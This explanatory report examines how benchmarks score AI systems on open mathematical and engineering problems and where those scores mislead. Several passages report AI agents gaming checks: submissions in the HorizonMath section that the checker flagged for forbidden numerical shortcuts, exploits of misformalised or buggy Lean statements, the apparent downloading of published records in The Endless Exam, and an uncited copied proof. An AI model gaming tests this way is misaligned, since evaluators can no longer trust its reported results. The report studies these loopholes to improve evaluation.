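Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that "very likely at least 10%" of the problems are unsolvable as stated, and probably fewer than 40%. In a set of 50, that range means 5 to 20 unsolvable problems, so an agent could solve at most 30 to 45. The table shows how this affects the interpretation of a score for a hypothetical agent that solves 15 problems.

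| Share of unsolvable problems | Highest reachable count | Score of a perfect agent | 15 solved, as a share of all 50 | 15 solved, as a share of the solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 90% | 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 30 | 60% | 30% | 50% |

A score of 30% could therefore mean that the agent solved a third of the solvable problems or half of them. Comparisons between agents on the same 50 problems are more reliable, because an agent with 15 solutions has solved one and a half times as many problems as an agent with 10, however many of the 50 are unsolvable.

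Retiring solved problems makes the difficulty worse, because the unsolvable ones stay in the set. After 15 retirements, 35 problems would remain, of which 5 to 20 (14% to 57%) would be unsolvable. If progress then stopped, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the agents' limits or unsolvable problems.

For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems that its contributors considered at least 80% likely to be solvable, but the mathematicians were often very unsure about estimates between 50% and 80%. Epoch AI advises readers to look at the importance of the solved problems instead of the percentage solved, and to conclude, for example, that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but made no major advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) argues that counting solved problems against a total has some value even if the total is flawed. Announcements of single results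 prove that AI can make important contributions, but only a list fixed in advance can show how common those contributions are.

### Formulas that match a number

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems and, unlike Epoch AI's set, public verifiers. Some verifiers check that an object has the required properties, and others check that a construction beats the best published result. Most of the problems, however, require a closed form, a finite formula for a number that researchers know only as a decimal. The verifier evaluates the formula and accepts it if it matches a reference value to 20 digits, or to fewer if the reference has fewer reliable digits.

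One such number is an integral from physics with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. This is strong evidence but not proof, because unequal numbers can be very close. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number but differs from one by less than a trillionth. Wang and colleagues call formulas that pass the check high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them. For this integral, they also give a derivation.

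An agent can match the digits without finding a formula, by computing the integral numerically or writing the decimal into its code. HorizonMath tries to prevent this by showing at most five significant digits in the prompt and having a language model look for forbidden operations. This compliance checker flagged 50 numerically correct submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's Codex harness, and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Those counts are several times the number of problems either system solved, so the numerical check alone would have been nearly useless as a score. But the result now depends partly on a model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker may miss a subtle loophole or reject a valid but unusual formula.

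The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%. Seven of the 13 were among the ten problems with known solutions, which serve to calibrate the test. It solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, or just under 6%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had also solved three of those six. Experts verified all six solutions.

### Formal proofs and what they prove

Benchmarks can cover general conjectures by using Lean, a formal language for proofs. Each conjecture is written as a formal statement with a placeholder for the proof. The agent replaces the placeholder with a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If the benchmark also accepts a proof of the negation, the task is still solvable when the conjecture is false, unlike a test that asks for an object that may not exist. A task would still be unsolvable if its conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved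 from Lean's axioms.

The largest collection of such statements is a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the library contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. The rest are solved problems and simpler supporting statements.

The kernel checks the proof of whatever formal statement it receives, and that statement may differ from what the mathematician meant. If someone formalises Goldbach's conjecture but omits the words "greater than 2", an agent could disprove the formal statement in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

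Contributors to the DeepMind library have fixed 291 errors of this kind, which they call misformalisations. Some arise when a person or a model mistranslates a clear statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of Lean benchmarks, gives the example of Erdős Problem 480, where the formal version required m, rather than n, to be non-zero. Others arise from faults in the source. The wording of Erdős Problem 728 on Bloom's website was vague, and when the AI system Aristotle proved a version of the problem in January 2026, nobody was sure at first whether Erdős had meant that version, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

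People can disagree about what a proof settled. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 as exploiting a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* describes a different flaw in the same statement, an unintended extra assumption, and reports that the proof did not use it.

An audit of 100 statements from the library gives an idea of how common such errors are. None of the 100 was an open problem. At least 14 did not faithfully express the original:

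- Seven were slightly different but still valid problems, and at least as hard.
- Four were impossible to prove as written, so even a perfect agent could score only 96%.
- Three were weaker than intended, so an agent could pass without proving the real claim.

The error rate may be different for open problems, because they have no known proof to help reveal a faulty statement. To compensate, the library's maintainers have people with mathematical and Lean expertise review each contribution, and more than a third of the statements are small tests of the definitions. Automated provers also regularly attempt the open problems, and the proofs they find often expose a mistake in the statement. If a system settles an open conjecture, a person inspects the statement again. The risk also varies by subject, and Adamczewski considers it relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, because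 these involve only whole numbers and elementary operations.

Checking formal statements by hand becomes difficult when AI produces proofs in bulk. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. In October OpenAI released work on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems.

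Epoch AI decided against using Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems for three reasons. It wanted problems from fields whose basic concepts Lean's library does not yet cover, and even where a problem can be stated in Lean, its solution may need concepts that the library lacks. It also wanted to test mathematical ability separately from skill at writing formal proofs. And it feared that Lean still contains obscure bugs that AI systems might exploit.

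Formalising a proof can be enormously expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a famous Erdős problem about distances between points. The solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. An agent with a correct proof could therefore fail a Lean benchmark because it ran out of money while formalising the proof.

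### Budgets and repeated attempts on Erdős problems

Epoch AI nevertheless used Lean for its next benchmark of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. DeepMind's library supplied 50 of the formal statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

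The design guards against exploitable bugs by running the agent in one isolated container and checking its submission in another with a program called Comparator. Comparator requires the submitted statement and all its definitions to be identical to the trusted copy, forbids extra axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Tampering with its own copy of Lean doesn't help the agent, but a bug in the kernel or in Comparator could still let a false proof through. Neither container has network access, so the agent gets an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

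In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. At $300 per attempt, Astra's expected cost is roughly $10,000 per solution.

GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős Problem 1, which dates back to 1931 and concerns how small the numbers in a set can be if all its subsets have different sums, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Epoch AI did not count the disproof because it cost $405, which exceeded the limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The model could therefore spend more than intended.

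Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets or a different setup. Across all attempts, including the official run, the model resolved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
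| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model resolved the two conjectures from the official run in every attempt, each time for less than $300, so those successes were not luck. All its successes on the other three cost more than $300. The official score of 3% therefore reflects the $300 limit as much as the model's mathematical ability. Repeated attempts also mattered, because a single attempt at Problem 548 or 571 would probably have failed even with a larger budget. However, the evidence is limited, because Epoch AI varied both the budget and the setup and made only three or four attempts at each of these problems.

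All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, but the additional work resolved only two conjectures that the official run had not. The model completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without resolving any. Epoch AI reports the result of five out of 68 after repeated attempts separately from the score of two out of 68 with one attempt per problem, because the two are not comparable.

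By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The increase from the official score to 17 does not measure progress under equal conditions. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in the release cost $100 to $1,000, which overlaps with Epoch AI's limit. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and its model did not have to formalise every proof.

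## Scoring against a reference quantity

A cap set is a collection of strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 that contains no forbidden triple. Three different strings form a forbidden triple if their digits in every position are either all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each string length, which they call the dimension. For dimension ten, Zhang's *The Endless Exam* (2026) gives 2,432 strings as the best published result and 5,619 as a proven upper bound. Nobody knows where the maximum lies between those numbers, so a pass-or-fail verifier would need an arbitrary pass mark. A program can instead check a submitted set for forbidden triples, count its strings and compare the count with a reference quantity, which is a fixed number such as a baseline, the best published value or a proven bound.

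### Formulas for an unknown optimum

Relative quality compares a submission's value, a, with the reference value, h, so that higher is better. It is a/h when the aim is to maximise and h/a when the aim is to minimise. For example, a hypothetical cap set with 2,500 strings, scored against a reference of 2,432, would have a relative quality of 2,500/2,432 = 1.028. In a minimisation task, the aim might be to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix with as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The best published algorithm needs 61 and the school method needs 80, so the school method has a relative quality of 61/80 = 0.76.

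A score of 0.76 is generous for a textbook method. A position score corrects this by measuring from a baseline s instead of from zero. It is (a − s)/(h − s), where a is the agent's result and h is the reference. The score is 0 if the agent only matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the reference. The formula also works for minimisation, because both differences change sign.

Gap closed measures how far the agent's result a moves from the reference h towards a proven bound b. The formula is ln(a/h)/ln(b/h) for maximisation and ln(h/a)/ln(h/b) for minimisation, and a result no better than the reference scores 0. The invented cap set scores ln(1.028)/ln(2.310) = 0.0276/0.837, or 3.3%. Because of the logarithms, every 10% improvement closes the same share of the gap. Without them, the score would be 2.1%, which is the 68 additional strings divided by the difference of 3,187 between the reference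 and the bound.

The table applies the three formulas to cap sets of different sizes. The baseline is a standard construction with 2,240 strings.

| Strings in the cap set | Relative quality | Position between 2,240 and 2,432 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 0.921 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,400 | 0.987 | 83% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 1.028 | 135% | 3.3% |
| 5,619 | 2.310 | 1,760% | 100% |

Depending on the reference quantity, the invented set of 2,500 is slightly better than the record, a third further from the baseline than the record is, or only slightly closer to the bound. Reaching the bound in the last row may be impossible, since a proven bound is only a size that no cap set can exceed. In six dimensions, the best known cap set has 112 strings, which equals the bound, so that problem is solved. In twelve dimensions, the record is 12,928 and the bound is 50,571.

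### The Endless Exam

Zhang's benchmark has 69 tasks from 14 families of mathematical construction problems. Besides cap sets and matrix multiplication, the families include graphs, error-correcting codes and arrangements of points. The designer can create larger tasks in each family by raising a parameter, such as the number of dimensions. To Zhang's knowledge, nobody knows the optimum for any of the 69 tasks.

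The reference is the best published construction for 30 tasks and a baseline that Zhang built with known constructions and search programs for the other 39. The overall score is 100 times the mean relative quality and has no upper limit. An invalid or missing answer counts as zero.

Two verifiers check the answers. The second uses separate code to repeat the mathematical checks on every construction that the first accepts. They agreed on all the models' constructions and all 69 reference constructions, and they rejected every faulty example in Zhang's tests. They share the code that reads answers and expands compact descriptions, so a mistake there could cause errors in both. Strict formats also cause false rejections. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero for a valid code of 19,683 strings because it wrote the rows as lists of integers instead of strings of digits.

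Zhang first tested nine models without tools, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model had one response per task, with up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.9 at medium effort but 43.7 at high effort, where 32 of its 69 responses ran out of tokens. Three models then repeated the tasks with code execution, web access and up to two hours per task.

| Model at high effort | Overall score | Mean relative quality, published references | Mean relative quality, baselines | Valid answers |
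|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | 143.2 | 0.998 | 1.76 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with tools | 180.1 | 0.985 | 2.43 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with tools | 119.4 | 0.961 | 1.37 | 66 |

With tools, Astra matched 29 of the 30 published references, and Opus and Luna each matched 23. No model beat any of the references, with or without tools.

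### Retrieval or construction

An agent with web access can match a published record by downloading it. Zhang acknowledges this but does not report how often it happened. The benchmark's own files were online when Opus was tested, but not when Astra and Luna were. An audit of Opus's logs found no direct access to those files, but it would not have counted downloading a record from a mathematician's website as direct access.

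The results suggest a good deal of retrieval. Luna matched 23 of the 30 published references with tools and none without them. With tools, Astra wrote only about 6,500 tokens per task, which is little for reasoning out a record construction but enough to find one online or write a search program.

One of the tasks is to colour the numbers from 1 to N with eight colours so that no colour contains two numbers and their sum, with N as large as possible. Zhang's search program reached 3,280 after ten seconds and had got no further after ten minutes. A 2026 paper reached 5,362. With tools, all three models submitted colourings of exactly 5,362 numbers, and they are unlikely to have all reached this number without the paper. They may still have done some work, since an agent that reads a description of a method has to turn it into a valid colouring.

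Some of the 39 tasks with baselines provide better evidence that the agents constructed their answers. In the Heilbronn problem, the agent places points in a square or triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For 50 points in a square, Astra, Luna and Opus had relative qualities of 2.9, 4.6 and 6.0. If all three had copied the same published arrangement, their results would have been equal.

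Astra's 29 matches therefore show that it can produce record constructions when the literature is available, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that it could have found those constructions alone. Its score without tools is better evidence of that, although a model may also remember constructions from its training data.

### A few large ratios in a mean

Opus has a higher overall score than Astra, 180 to 143, even though Astra did better on the published references. No agent beat a published reference, so no ratio on those 30 tasks exceeds 1. Ratios against the 39 baselines have no upper limit, and one of them accounts for most of Opus's lead.

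In that task, the agent looks for a large set of strings of 64 digits, again using 0, 1 and 2. Any three strings must have at least one position where their digits all differ. Zhang's baseline has 19,683 strings. Astra found 177,147, which is 9 times as many, and Opus found 531,441, which is 27 times as many. The difference of 18 between these two ratios, averaged over 69 tasks, accounts for 26 of the 37 points between the two models. The ten Heilbronn tasks account for another 12, and on the remaining 58 tasks Astra is slightly ahead.

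The ratio of 27 also depends on what the program counts. Agents can describe such a set by a grid of digits, and each independent row they add triples the number of strings. Astra's grid had 11 rows, and Opus's set corresponds to 12, the most the answer format allows for this task. Opus's set is therefore three times as large as Astra's when counted in strings, but 9% larger when counted in rows.

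A geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme ratios. It is the nth root of the product of the n ratios, (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n). A result twice as good as the reference and a result half as good have a geometric mean of 1, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The geometric mean also keeps the ranking of agents the same whichever references are used, because a new reference multiplies every agent's mean by the same factor. With an arithmetic mean, a new reference can change the ranking. Astra and Opus both found 59,049 strings in the 64-digit task without tools. If Zhang had used that number as the reference, Opus's overall lead would have been just under 20 points instead of 37.

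Zhang's results for the individual tasks and families imply a geometric mean of about 1.33 for Opus and at most about 1.28 for Astra. Capping every ratio at 1 before averaging puts Astra ahead instead.

| Summary of the results with tools | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published references matched, of 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios × 100 | 143.2 | 180.1 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios × 100 | at most 128 | 133 |
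| Arithmetic mean with ratios capped at 1 × 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Mean gap closed, 64 tasks with proven bounds | 6.3% | 7.5% |

The geometric mean has its own defect, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. Luna failed three of the 69 tasks, so its geometric mean is 0 despite 66 valid answers. An evaluator could replace each zero with a small positive number. Compared with counting the failures as ties with the reference, using 0.01 would lower Luna's mean by 18%, and using 0.0001 would lower it by 33%. Because any such number is arbitrary, reporting failures separately is clearer.

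The differences between Opus and Astra may also be partly due to chance. Zhang ran each model only once per task, so the published confidence intervals show only how the means vary with the selection of tasks. Even without variation between runs, the intervals for the 39 baselines overlap widely, at 1.52 to 4.10 for Opus and 1.43 to 2.30 for Astra.

### Raw and logarithmic scales

The choice of scale can more than double a score on a single task. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to improve the algorithms in ten machine-learning research projects. An agent has four hours to rewrite the code. The evaluators then run the code from the start and measure the resulting model.

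In one project, the algorithm removes part of a language model's weights and is meant to preserve the model's ability to predict text, which is measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely next words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The project's original algorithm produces a model with a perplexity of 53.4, and one submission lowered this to 16.2.

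On the raw scale, the submission covered 37.2 of the 52.4 points between the original algorithm and perfection, or 71%. On the logarithmic scale, it covered (ln 53.4 − ln 16.2)/ln 53.4 = 1.19/3.98, or 30%. Chi and colleagues use the logarithmic scale because perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, a kind of error that other tasks in the benchmark measure directly. They based this choice on the type of measure rather than the results, so they could not pick the more flattering figure afterwards.

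The 30% figure probably still understates the achievement. No model can predict every next word of an ordinary text with certainty, so part of the distance to a perplexity of 1 is impossible to cover, though nobody knows how much.

To average scores across the ten tasks, Chi and colleagues give 0 to a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 to the original algorithm and 1 to the optimum. An improvement that covers 30% of the distance from the original algorithm to the optimum scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Because the original algorithm scores only 0.1, an agent loses little by making a project worse. An agent that ruins one project and covers a quarter of the distance in another averages (0 + 0.325)/2 = 0.16, more than the 0.1 it would get for leaving both alone. The mean over all 290 attempts was 0.166, even though 124 of them left the project worse than before. The best system, Claude Opus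 5, averaged 0.250.

### Ceilings and anchors

A position score needs an upper reference as well as a baseline, and designers choose it in very different ways. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a "ceiling", an estimate of what current technology can achieve. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and scores the agent's work on hidden test cases. The baseline is usually the agent's starting solution. Results below the baseline count as 0%, and results above the ceiling count as 100%.

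The ceilings come from five sources:

- Six are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set.
- Six are estimated engineering limits, such as the highest speed that a chip allows.
- Four add a margin to the best known result. One of these asks for a concrete building that costs 0.37% less than the best known design.
- Eight come from a model or from a reference solution.
- Two are targets that the task's authors set.

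An agent's score depends on the choice of ceiling as well as on the agent's work. Suppose that an agent cuts a program's running time from 100 seconds to 60. If the ceiling, the time that would earn 100%, is 50 seconds, the agent scores 80%, but if it is 20 seconds, the agent scores 50%. Cole and colleagues warn that some of their ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, which they say is not a percentage of human ability. They also rejected tasks on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, so low scores are partly a result of the selection.

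*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses published results as the upper reference, or anchor. Its agents tune hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, in 30 machine-learning projects. The position score becomes erratic when the baseline is close to the anchor. If the baseline reaches 90.0% accuracy and the anchor 90.5%, an agent with 92% scores 4 and an agent with 88% scores −4. The benchmark therefore limits each score to between −1 and 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for beating the anchor.

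They also report the plain ratio to the anchor, which gives a different impression. Random search, which tries settings without learning from the results, averages 62.6% of the anchor. Its average position is −0.034, which means that on average it did slightly worse than its starting settings. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averages 79.5% of the anchor and has an average position of 0.407. The anchors may be too high for this test, since each run used only about 10% of the original training budget.

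*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, defines an agent's gain as its result minus the best known one, so any positive gain is a new record. Three agent systems using models from 2025 attempted ten of the tasks, and none achieved a positive gain. The closest result was CodeAct's on a circle-packing task, where the aim is to maximise the sum of the radii. Its sum was 0.008, or 0.3%, below the best known sum of 2.635.

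InnoGym's averages are hard to interpret. The gains are in each task's own units, so an agent that failed completely at circle packing would lose 2.6 points, while one that failed almost completely at another task lost almost 100. The averages also leave out tasks without a valid submission. The three systems' figures therefore cover seven, six and five tasks, and a system can improve its average by submitting nothing valid for a task it would otherwise do badly at.

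*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also scores how quickly an agent improves. It studies black-box optimisation, in which an agent looks for the best input to a system, such as the settings of a database or the layout of a chip, by trying inputs and observing the results. Rules specific to each task convert the results to a common quality scale. The quality of the best result so far, averaged over all trials, makes up 70% of the score, and the quality of the final best result makes up the other 30%.

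This rule rewards early success. Suppose one agent reaches a quality of 0.8 on the first of ten trials and never improves, while another stays at 0.2 for nine trials and reaches 1.0 on the last. The first agent scores 0.80, and the second scores 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.50, although it found the better solution. The rule makes sense when every trial is expensive. It would be a poor choice for an open mathematical problem, where only the best construction matters.

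### Weak and outdated references

If a reference is weaker than a published result, an agent can beat it by copying that result. Published constructions are better than Zhang's baselines on some tasks, including some Heilbronn tasks. On one task with error-correcting codes, Astra and Opus both beat the baseline by 0.9%. Zhang traces the improvement to a component with 108 codewords, which was already in a published table, while the baseline used one with 107.

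Short computing times make some baselines weaker still. Zhang's search programs ran for ten seconds per task. Running them for ten minutes roughly doubled the result on six Heilbronn tasks. The agents had up to two hours and averaged ratios of 2.1 to 2.9 on Heilbronn tasks, so much of their advantage there may come from longer computation. In eight other families, the longer search improved the baseline by less than 10% on every task Zhang measured.

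Zhang also adjusted the procedures behind some baselines after collecting model responses. The adjustments used separate problems and applied equally to all models, which limits the risk of favouring one. Fixing all references before any test would remove that risk.

Proven bounds can be weak too. For the Heilbronn task with 46 points, the bound is 48 times the baseline because it comes from a simple argument about dividing up the square, and nobody expects an arrangement to come near it. Even a perfect agent might score far below 100%, so the fact that Opus closed 7.5% of the gap on average does not mean it achieved 7.5% of the possible improvement.

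The strength of a reference can vary within a family of problems, which makes scores hard to compare across sizes. Zhang asked for graphs with as many vertices as possible, in which each vertex has at most four neighbours and a short path connects any two vertices. Without tools, Astra built a graph with 192 vertices when paths could have up to five steps and one with 195 when they could have up to seven. Its relative quality fell from 0.53 to 0.15 because the published record is 364 vertices for the five-step limit and 1,320 for the seven-step limit.

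Published records go out of date. For the colouring task with eight colours, an older construction reached 5,041, a 2021 paper reached 5,286 and the 2026 paper reached 5,362. If the benchmark still used 5,041, an agent that downloaded the newest colouring would score 1.064 and appear to have broken the record. Zhang keeps the references fixed within each version of the benchmark so that scores stay comparable. Uncapped ratios are easy to convert when a reference changes. A score of 1.049 against 5,041 becomes 1.049 × 5,041/5,362 = 0.986. Capped scores can't be converted because they don't include the size of any improvement above the cap.

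Small errors in a reference matter when agents are close to it. InnoGym's results list 2.635 as the best known value for circle packing, but a later passage gives 2.65 as the AI system AlphaEvolve's result. The second figure looks like a slip. If it were correct, the best agent would fall short by 0.023 instead of 0.008.

### Beating a number and making a discovery

AlphaEvolve, developed by Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs. An evaluator scores each version, and the models then rewrite the best ones. Georgiev and others tested it on 67 mathematical problems in a 2025 study, which Zhang cites. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. For 26 circles packed into a square, it raised the record sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.635, a relative quality of 1.0004.

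The new packing is a record that anyone can check, but it is a list of positions and radii for 26 circles only. It does not show why the arrangement is good or how to pack 27. AlphaEvolve also found constructions that work for a range of sizes. These are closer to what mathematicians usually mean by a discovery, because other people can understand and extend them. A score based on one size would not distinguish between the two achievements. It could even rank the less interesting one higher, since a general method may do slightly worse than a specialised search at any particular size.

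A high ratio can also come from a familiar idea. In twelve dimensions, Astra built a cap set of 12,544 strings without tools by joining each string in a 112-string set to every string in the same set. This technique is standard, yet the resulting cap set has a relative quality of 0.97. Mathematicians had to find better constructions to close the remaining 3%, so the last few hundredths of the scale can be much harder to gain than all the rest.

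Evaluators can learn more by examining how an agent improved its result. Chi and colleagues classified the 263 submissions that changed anything in their machine-learning projects. In 141 of them, the agent adjusted only settings such as training time and hyperparameters. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by giving it a different objective, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Both groups contain submissions that beat the original algorithm, but only a change to the learning method could be a new algorithm. The difference in averages does not prove that such changes raised the scores, because agents with more reasoning effort made them more often and may also have worked better in other ways.

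Zhang and colleagues try to measure originality directly. A model summarises the method behind each submission, and GPT-5 rates how much it differs from each known solution in InnoGym's collection. The novelty score is the smallest of these differences, on a scale from 0 to 100. A published method that is missing from the collection could therefore look new. A high novelty score also doesn't show that a method works well. The highest score in the main test, 83, went to a submission whose result was 99% below the best known one.

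## Expert curation and the errors audits found

Even when a program can check an answer, such as by counting the strings in a cap set, experts have to decide which problems are worth testing. They also discard trivial or badly stated problems, write the answers or tests, and decide what counts as success. Auditors who rechecked this work found errors in a large share of the tasks in several prominent benchmarks.

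### Which problems matter

The problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems fall into four tiers of notability, which Epoch AI defines mainly by how mathematicians would react to a solution.

| Tier | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. |
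| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this. |
| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably take the time to understand the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, which could be one of the best of the year. |

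Every problem must reach at least the lowest tier. When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the most modest one, because it did not want to downgrade a problem after AI had solved it. The tiers are still predictions, and some will be wrong. Epoch AI later removed Brian's hypergraph problem as not notable enough. The problem came from a conjecture published in 2019, so it was also too recent for the lowest tier.

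In comments for Epoch AI, the benchmark's three editors differ on how much the selection guarantees. Dan Romik calls the open status of the problems a "strong, honest signal of their difficulty level" and finds them all interesting. Daniel Litt does not care for some of them, though he defers to specialists, and suspects that existing papers may already imply some of the solutions. Thomas Bloom expects every mathematician to object to a few of the choices and notes that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until somebody found a short proof.

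Their disagreement matters because solving an open problem is impressive only if the problem is hard, and a problem may be open only because few people have tried it. Litt therefore thinks people can judge many of the problems only in retrospect, by asking whether the solution contained a new idea or just used more computing power. Bloom advises readers to study the methods and the experts' comments on them as well as the scorecard.

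### Research questions with withheld answers

Experts can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting questions whose answers they have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten such questions, each from a different team member's research. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, on 13 February 2026.

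Every question was known to be solvable, and its author knew where the difficulty was. Most came from lemmas, which are intermediate steps in larger works. The experiment therefore tested only the last stage of research, after somebody has found the right question and the concepts needed to answer it.

The team tried roughly 20 questions on commercial models before choosing ten. They dropped a question if a model found an existing answer they had not known about, or if a model could not restate the question correctly from a one-page description. This screening could itself have leaked the questions, because Google kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30, even though the team had turned off data sharing for training.

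The ten contributors commented on the best attempts by Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, but there was no official grading. They judged the solutions to two questions, the ninth and tenth, to be essentially correct. Tamara Kolda considered the solution to the tenth better than her own because it required less computation. She then searched the literature and found its main idea in an existing paper.

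The authors' knowledge helped them recognise solutions that avoided the difficulty. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process with a particular long-run distribution, and the models offered a general recipe that works for any distribution, which her question had ruled out as trivial. Paul Nelson had asked for one function that works in every case, but some attempts constructed a different function for each case, which is much easier. Although the team had believed that the answers had never been online, Martin Hairer found that ChatGPT had cited a note on his homepage as a detailed proof. The note contained only a short sketch.

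OpenAI also tried the questions with a model it was still training. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company first said that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct and later raised the number to six. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". There was no official count to compare with the company's because there were no agreed referees.

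### The pass mark for a proof

The second round, in June 2026, had a formal procedure. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with a human solution that an expert had already checked. Thirty referees, two or three per solution, then graded the AI solutions without knowing which system had written them. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

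The boundary between minor and major revisions therefore determined who passed. The organisers told referees who found an error in a solution to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the revisions were minor.

A correct solution could not fail for poor writing or missing citations. Three systems passed the second problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem as a variant of his own theorem. One system followed his paper line by line in places and copied its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission like this immediately.

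Referees also had to decide how much of an answer was enough. The third problem asked for which values of a probability p a certain inequality holds. Nobody has a complete answer, and the authors' proof covers only values up to 10^−46. A system called ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appeared to be new. All three referees recommended passing the answer.

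Even the best system's total is unclear. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the system's developers, reports six accepted solutions out of ten and attributes one failure to repeated timeouts in OpenAI's service. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives "six or seven". First Proof (2026) later announced that the system had reached nine in the next round, two more than before, which implies a total of seven in this round.

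A stricter standard could have produced a lower total. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes separate grading policies for mathematical olympiads and First Proof problems. Under the olympiad policy, omitting a difficult argument that the proof needs is a substantial error. Under the First Proof policy, the same omission is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails. Experts often leave such steps to the reader, so the second policy is reasonable for research. But referees in the second round noticed that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Under a lenient policy, the most common kind of gap in AI proofs would therefore count as minor.

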